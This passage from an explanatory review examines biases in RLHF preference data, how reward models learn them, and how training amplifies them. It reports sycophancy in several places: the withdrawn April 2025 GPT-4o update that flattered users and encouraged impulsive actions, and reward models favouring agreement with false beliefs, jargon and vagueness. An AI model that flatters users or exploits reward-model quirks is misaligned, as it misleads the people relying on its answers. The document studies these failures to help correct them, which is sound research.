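| Answers from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo (*Chatbot Arena*) | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |
| Answers about images, without ties (*VisionArena*) | 72% | 77% |
| Programs (*BigCodeArena*) | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |
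| Research reports (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*) | – | 71.4% |
| Persuasive arguments (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | – | 56.0% |

If voters agree with experts less often than experts agree with one another, the voters are probably making extra mistakes. The Chatbot Arena paper attributes most of the gap in agreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The gap is clear in the comparison with Llama 2, but in the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo, one expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert.

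Agreement rates also depend on whether researchers count ties, a choice described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In the VisionArena data, counting ties lowers agreement between voters and experts from 72% to 56%, and among experts from 77% to 59%.

A reward model can predict raters' choices better than raters predict one another's, including when the popular choice is a mistake. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* therefore sets the limit too low when it treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on their labels. If 83% of experts would choose the same report in each pair, two experts would agree about 71.4% of the time, but a model that always picked the more popular report would match 83% of their labels. The limit is 71.4% only if every pair either splits experts evenly or produces no disagreement.

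### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether some ratings express no preference. Within each of two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, they looked for raters who had scored the same or similar items differently. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Most preference datasets can't be audited this way, because a rater seldom sees the same item twice.

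One audit of PRISM and PluriHarms used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts and counted a rater as inconsistent if their two scores differed by at least 15 points. Raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. An appendix reports 54.9% at the same similarity cut-off, from a much larger pool of pairs, and the rate barely changes between loosely similar prompts and identical ones. It should change more if the measure separates real inconsistency from reasonable differences. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers, so in some of the others the rater may have thought one answer was better.

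The stricter test used 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types:

| Type of response | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to give a score | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | She forms a view on the spot, from whatever comes to mind | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
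| Measurement artefact | She misreads the item or misunderstands the task | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | She cares about the issue but hasn't made up her mind | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

One proposal is to exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences while answering, and fix tasks that cause artefacts. Genuine preferences should go into training, with methods that allow for differences in values.

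The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the inconsistent repeats, but this figure doesn't measure their share of all ratings. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reason to care about an item. They could imagine none for greetings, so they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. A careless click would produce the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that raters who pass attention checks are also inconsistent, but these raters can still lose concentration later.

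PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The averages show which of these differences could mislead a reward model. On a pair of requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of raters scored the two more than 30 points apart, but the mean scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the differences nearly cancelled out. On the reactor pair, 24.2% scored the two that far apart, and the means were 79.6 and 64.7. Because raters leaned the same way, a model could learn to treat one wording as safer. That conclusion depends on the researchers' judgement that the two requests are equally dangerous.

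### Removing inconsistent raters

To study the effect on majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency, which needs no repeated items. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of her scores

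If a rater's scores for self-harm prompts have a variance of 400 and random sets of her scores have a variance of 800, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means her scores vary as much within a theme as across themes.

The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's introduction mistakenly describes this gap as the shift that filtering causes. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the average by only half the gap, about 6.6 points.

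According to the paper, filtering also changes the majority judgment of whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation described in its appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with draws from all raters, the majority judgment changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half voted. The judgment would change most easily for prompts with scores near 50.

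These results don't show that the filter corrects a bias. One self-harm prompt might ask how to support a friend, and another might ask for methods. A careful rater who scores them 5 and 95 has a high variance within the theme, while a rater who reacts to the topic and scores them 90 and 95 has a low variance. The filter would tend to keep the second rater, who is also harsher.

Random carelessness could also explain part of the gap. Careless scores tend towards the middle of the scale, which lowers the average for very harmful prompts and raises it for harmless ones. Carelessness would therefore be the likelier explanation if the less consistent raters rated harmless prompts as more harmful than other raters did. If they were more lenient on every prompt, the filter would be removing a point of view from the data.

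Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits predicted very little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude a particular demographic group. It would still exclude more of the people who are permissive about harm, and how permissive to be is partly a question of values. A developer could give the lenient raters the same prompts again, with more time and clearer instructions, and treat any leniency that persisted as their considered view rather than an error. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

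In the paper's example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels adds only $250 to a budget of $5,000. But the recommended 15 to 20 repeats per rater give only a rough estimate of each rater's consistency. If a rater is consistent on 80% of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. The estimate is precise enough to flag someone who guesses, but not to rank ordinary raters.

### What a reward model takes up from a dataset

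An audit can also examine what a reward model learned from the labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 preference labels about helpfulness and harmlessness. It compared two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both had trained on the same three datasets, but only one had also trained on HH-RLHF.

GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. The researchers called helpfulness and harmlessness target features, because the dataset was meant to teach them, and called the rest, such as eloquence and positive tone, spoiler features. They then fitted the formula

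reward = baseline for the prompt + Σ β × (1 if the text has the feature, 0 if not)

where β is how many points a feature adds to the reward when the others stay the same:

| Measure | Without HH-RLHF | With HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Points for harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Points for eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Pairs on which the model prefers the raters' choice | 57% | 74% |

Training on the labels gave the model a preference for harmlessness and weakened its existing preference for eloquence. A finished reward model's preference for a surface feature may therefore come from earlier training rather than from the raters whose labels are being audited.

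After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model still preferred the answer that raters had rejected in 26% of pairs, which the researchers call alignment resistance. This includes 18% of pairs where both reward models disagreed with the raters and 8% where only the model trained on HH-RLHF did. GPT-4 Turbo often agreed with the reward models instead of the raters. When it had a preference, it agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both reward models also agreed with them, but on only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with them.

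Some of those labels may be mistakes that the reward models were right not to copy. The AI models could also share a bias, and experts would have to relabel the data to find out which explanation is right. Many of the disputed pairs may be close calls, since GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. A 74% match is also about as good as the agreement between two of OpenAI's raters in 2022.

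A regression can't establish that a feature caused the higher reward, so Revel and colleagues had another language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. After the rewording, the reward model's choice matched the raters' on 71% of pairs, down from 74%. Of the features they tested, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. When rewording made the preferred answer less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the other answer rose by 13%.

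### Checking 40 million pairs

Errors in a popular dataset can reach many reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test, shared a base model or had trained on very similar data. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and used people and AI models to decide which to keep.

In the first stage, raters checked a small set of pairs under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt.

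A reward model trained on the AI labels then took a test on the human ones. For each test pair, the researchers looked for similar unchecked pairs to label next. They took eight if the reward model was wrong, and otherwise

8 × (1 − p), rounded up

where p is the probability it gave to the raters' choice. If p was 0.7 they took three pairs, and if it was 0.9 they took one. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs, concentrated where the reward model was weakest.

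The second stage used no new human labels. If the best reward model assigned high confidence to an existing label, the pair was kept without further checks. In the end, 26 million of the 40 million pairs remained.

Reward models trained on the curated data did well. One with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model tested, which had 70 billion. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, it scored 82.6 against 75.4. The new models also had newer base models, which may account for some of the gain, but Liu and colleagues report that removing parts of the process in tests confirmed the value of careful curation and human labels.

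The automatic stage will keep a pair in the data if the original raters preferred a confident falsehood and the reward model also scores it higher. Only the human checks in the first stage could catch such an error, and a rater who consults an AI assistant may miss it if the assistant makes the same mistake.

### The dispute over Arena votes

Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from Arena's leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that visitors skim the answers for a couple of seconds and reward length, formatting and emoji. In one of its two examples, the winning answer stated that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which actually has nearly twice the area.

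Surge AI sells human labelling, so it has a commercial interest in persuading developers that free votes are worthless. It doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. In the VisionArena data, voters disagreed with experts 44% of the time when ties counted, and experts disagreed with one another 41% of the time. If Surge AI counted ties, much of its 52% could be ordinary disagreement. Arena's own check found disagreement of only 17–27%, but it compared GPT-4 Turbo with weaker models, which probably made the choice easier.

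LMArena, the company behind the site, describes human preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex" and wants everyone to be able to contribute. On this view, a vote records what a visitor preferred, and an expert who disagrees hasn't shown that the vote is wrong. This defence is reasonable for a choice between two poems, but not for the cake pan example. Arena can adjust its ratings for style, but this can't detect a false claim.

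Surge AI's statement that the site has "no quality control" is overstated. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) lists bot protection, detection of malicious users and limits on how often people can vote. But these measures are meant to stop manipulation, and a sincere visitor who doesn't check the facts would pass them all.

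LMArena doesn't seem to have replied to Surge AI. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers a separate criticism, that large companies gain by testing many versions of a model before release and publishing the best. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of votes.

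Which model ranks first can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. Removing 9 of 39,716 votes, or 0.02%, changed which model ranked first. On MT-Bench, a smaller test with expert raters, changing the top model required removing 83 of 2,575 votes, or 3.2%.

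The nine votes were chosen because removing them would affect the ranking most, and removing nine at random would almost never have the same effect. The two models were versions of GPT-4 released a few months apart, and the leader had won only 55% of their direct contests. A ranking of two nearly equal models would be just as fragile if every vote were accurate. The finding is a good reason to ignore small differences in rank, but it doesn't measure how many votes are mistaken.

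### What the public cannot audit

Public datasets usually contain the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, timestamps are often available, but reliable rater identities often aren't. The datasets usually lack detailed task-assignment logs and records of time on task, breaks, workload and what the rater saw earlier.

If a preference dataset omits rater identities, outsiders can't tell whether two conflicting labels came from one inconsistent person or from two people who disagree, and they can't estimate any rater's confusion matrix. If it omits working times, they can't test for fatigue or the effects of distress. If it omits task logs, they can't tell whether medical answers got low ratings because the answers were unusually bad or because one strict rater handled them all.

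Developers could close much of this gap by replacing each rater's name with a random code and publishing the order and time of her labels. They would need to take care with small groups, where a rater's working patterns might identify her. Auditors can check the text of the answers without any of this information, which helps explain why outsiders know much more about length bias than about how fatigue affects raters.

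## How training enlarges a small bias

A bias in the raters' choices can grow during either of two training steps. First, the reward model learns to rely on a feature, for example by giving longer answers higher scores. Then RLHF trains the language model to earn high scores, so the language model uses that feature more often. As a result, a developer can't tell how strongly a bias will affect the finished language model even from a full audit of the labels.

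### From a slight preference to a fixed habit

In the second step, training looks for the language model with the highest value of

average reward − β × divergence

The divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting version. It is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the answers the new model gives. The number β sets the price of moving. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution:

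new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. So the reward minus β × ln(new probability / starting probability) must be the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives the formula.

Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, and the reward model learns this preference exactly. The longer answer then scores ln(55/45), or about 0.2, higher. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55. If half of the starting model's answers were long, about 98% of the trained model's answers will be.

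The result depends on β and on how common the feature was at the start:

| β | Long answers after training, if 50% were long before | Long answers after training, if 1% were long before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 36% |

When β is 1 and half the answers start out long, the model gives long answers exactly as often as raters prefer them. With any smaller β, it gives them more often than that. Differences in quality between answers don't weaken the effect, as long as quality is unrelated to length.

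Training enlarges good preferences in the same way. If the long answers also contained an error that lowered their score by 0.3, they would score 0.1 below the short answers, and their share would fall from 50% to 12%. Whether training makes a kind of answer more or less common depends on the combined effect of all its features on the reward model's score.

The formula describes an ideal end point, which real training may not reach. Values of β from different projects can be compared only if the rewards are on the same scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

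### Reward models that overshoot

A reward model may learn a preference as stronger or weaker than it really is. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The features were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which here means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

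For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites to cancel out some of the unintended changes that rewriting can introduce. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowd workers judged four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves, because the questions called for specialist knowledge.

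Four reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, and they also chose the vaguer answer far more often than people did. But they chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and the more sycophantic answer slightly less often.

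Across the five features, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The reward models favored features that people mildly disliked, so the models were making an error that these people mostly didn't make.

The error seems to have come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one answer used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. In ordinary data, a technical or long answer often has more substance too. People can recognise padding, but a reward model that has learned to treat length as a sign of substance will also reward padding.

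Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the preferences in the training data as human choices, which is only partly right. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that some 8,000 of the roughly 80,000 pairs came from a dataset designed to counteract biases such as the preference for length. The people who judged the rewritten pairs were also not those who produced the training labels. The study shows that reward models can depart from human judgement, but it therefore cannot show how much the models exaggerated the preferences of their own raters.

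The percentages also show only how often one answer scored higher than the other. A reward model that had perfectly learned a 55% preference for longer answers would still score the longer of two otherwise equal answers higher every time. To predict the effect of RLHF, a developer needs to know the size of the gap between the two scores.

To repair the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature, with some ordinary pairs mixed in for structure and jargon. The changes below are in percentage points:

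| Feature | How often the models chose the answer with more of it | How often they disagreed with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench barely changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than sampling error. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, probably because the models hadn't favoured those features more than people did, and the repair reduced their preference anyway. The new pairs train a model to favour a feature less, but don't show how much less.

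### When RLHF increases agreement with users

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the second step makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse the belief, and call the others corrections. For each group, take the average of exp(reward/β) and call it M. If Z is the same average over all answers, then

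change in share = p × (1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

In the length example, M is 55.3 for long answers and 1 for the others, and Z is 28.2. The share of long answers rises by 0.25 × 54.3 / 28.2 = 0.48, from 50% to 98%.

Agreement therefore rises exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. If β is large, so that training changes the model only slightly, the condition becomes simpler: agreeing answers must have a higher average reward than corrections. The researchers then trace that gap back to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the gap in average reward equals the average of

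ln(P / (1 − P))

over all pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction, where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing one.

This average can be negative even if raters usually choose the agreeing answer. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses something dangerous and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons. But the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so agreeing answers have the lower average reward.

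Training can still increase agreement despite that negative average. If half of the answers agree at the start, their share falls slightly when β is 20, but rises to 57% when β is 1 and to nearly 100% when β is 0.05. Stronger training removes the dangerous endorsements and keeps the mild ones, which score higher than any correction. Strong training can also favor corrections if a few of them score very well, even if the average correction scores badly.

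When β is small, training can greatly enlarge a bias even if the factor p × (1 − p) starts close to zero. In the length example, a habit that began in 1% of answers reached 36%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor is close to zero for a model that is highly confident about the facts, but their statement that this effectively removes the problem is too reassuring in such cases.

The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Three public reward models scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

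They then tested best-of-N selection, where a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. If each answer has a 50% chance of having a favoured feature and the answers are otherwise equal, the pick from only six answers has that feature 98% of the time, however little the feature adds to the score. As N grew, the picked answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This result is less surprising because the same reward model had sorted the prompts and picked the answers, although the sorting used answers from a different language model.

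Style may explain some of the measured advantage. Answers written to please may sound warmer or more assertive, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. The reward models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Still, the mixed result fits Yang and colleagues' finding that preference training raised sycophancy in only some of their comparisons.

The proposed remedy subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest amount that stops agreement from rising is

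β × ln(M_agree / M_correct)

or zero if this is negative. In an example with a gap of 0.2, it is exactly 0.2. The developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false, and a language model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers proved that this correction changes the result of RLHF as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it.

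They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that rater always has the same misconceptions as the prompt's writer. Arena's voters prefer answers that agree with them by large margins, which is consistent with this conjecture.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained partly on users' reactions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

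The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Because rewards add up, a small change of this kind can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal lowers the reward for a flattering answer by 0.1 and the new signal raises it by 0.15, so the total goes from −0.1 to +0.05. With β = 0.05, and with half the answers flattering at the start, training would produce flattery in 12% of answers without the new signal and in 73% with it.

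OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. Such trials count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so they would tend to share any bias in the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

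OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

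The episode shows that a sycophantic model can pass a large developer's tests and please its trial users. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

If a reward model likes long answers, an obvious remedy is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tried this while training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a public reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and repeated each version four times:

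| Measure | Before RLHF | No length penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated in its trivia answers | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But with the larger penalty, the model got far more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Ordinary RLHF without the penalty caused none of these problems, and a test that used only multiple-choice questions would not have revealed them.

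When a model stops exploiting one feature during training and starts exploiting another, the researchers call it "reward bias substitution." They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

The experiment supports only part of that explanation. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. The researchers didn't check whether the reward model was rewarding confidence in these runs, so the penalty may have damaged the model's open-ended answers in some other way. The loss of accuracy also varied a lot between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for trivia accuracy under the larger penalty. The experiment tested one language model with one reward model.

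A length penalty might also encourage models to agree with users. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

### Why a fixed set of answers isn't enough

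Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible results of a correction by whether, after training, the true quality of the language model's answers has changed and whether any other irrelevant feature has shifted. A feature is irrelevant if it doesn't itself make an answer better.

| True quality | No other irrelevant feature shifts | Another irrelevant feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
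| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A further category, audit-distribution sensitivity, covers corrections whose result depends on which set of answers the developer used to design them. For example, a length correction might succeed if it is based on human labels but fail if it is based on an AI judge's labels.

Developers usually test a corrected reward model by having it score a fixed set of answers. The researchers proved that no such test can reliably distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

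The proof uses one reward model, one correction and one test set, but four different starting language models. The test results are identical in all four cases, because the starting model plays no part in them. The results of training differ, because features go together in different ways in each model's answers. If the features follow bell curves and the reward is a weighted sum of them, removing length from the reward changes average confidence by

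−(covariance of length and confidence × weight removed) / β

Suppose length and confidence are measured in standard deviations, the weight on length was 0.2, and β is 0.05. If a model's longer answers tend to be less confident, with a covariance of −0.25 between the two, removing the reward for length raises its confidence by one standard deviation. The same change has no effect on confidence in a model where the two are unrelated.

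Tests that check only which answer scores higher also miss changes in the size of the gap between scores. If a correction halves every score, the reward model ranks answers as before, but a gap of 0.2 becomes 0.1. With β = 0.05, the favoured feature then ends up in 88% of answers instead of 98%.

A fixed test can also pool answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-N selection and RLHF compare answers to the same prompt. The researchers re-examined a published correction that cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole set of answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correction left all four of the most recent reward models favouring shorter answers, and in three of them the link between length and reward was stronger than before. On a set of maths problems, it left all four with a stronger preference for longer answers than before.

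### Testing the trained model

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had successfully mitigated the bias. In five, true quality appeared to fall in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the researchers' own tests. Another twelve improved the trained model's results, but their studies tracked too few other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen had too little evidence to classify. Most of these corrections may well work, since missing evidence doesn't mean a method failed. No study in the survey measured confidence after training, though length corrections seem likely to affect it.

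The testing of the repair in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* has the same limitation. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it on rewritten pairs and on RewardBench, both fixed sets, but didn't train a language model with the repaired reward models.

To test a correction, the developer should use both the original and the corrected reward model, either for best-of-N selection or for a short run of RLHF, and compare the resulting answers. The developer should measure the answers' true quality and at least their length, confidence and sycophancy. The test should use at least two starting models from different families, because the starting model affects the results. The developer should also report how much the correction changed the spread of the reward scores.

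If quality falls, the developer can try removing only part of the feature's weight. If quality improves with, say, half the correction, the full correction was too large. If no partial correction helps, the feature probably carried useful information, as length does when longer answers are more complete.

Measuring true quality is the hardest part. The measure has to be independent of the reward model, or it will share the reward model's errors. Ordinary human ratings may not be good enough. Wen and colleagues found a rise in false approvals after RLHF, which suggests that RLHF can make wrong answers harder for people to catch. Questions with known answers avoid this problem, but they cover only some of what people ask. The test also can't rule out a shift to a feature that nobody measured.
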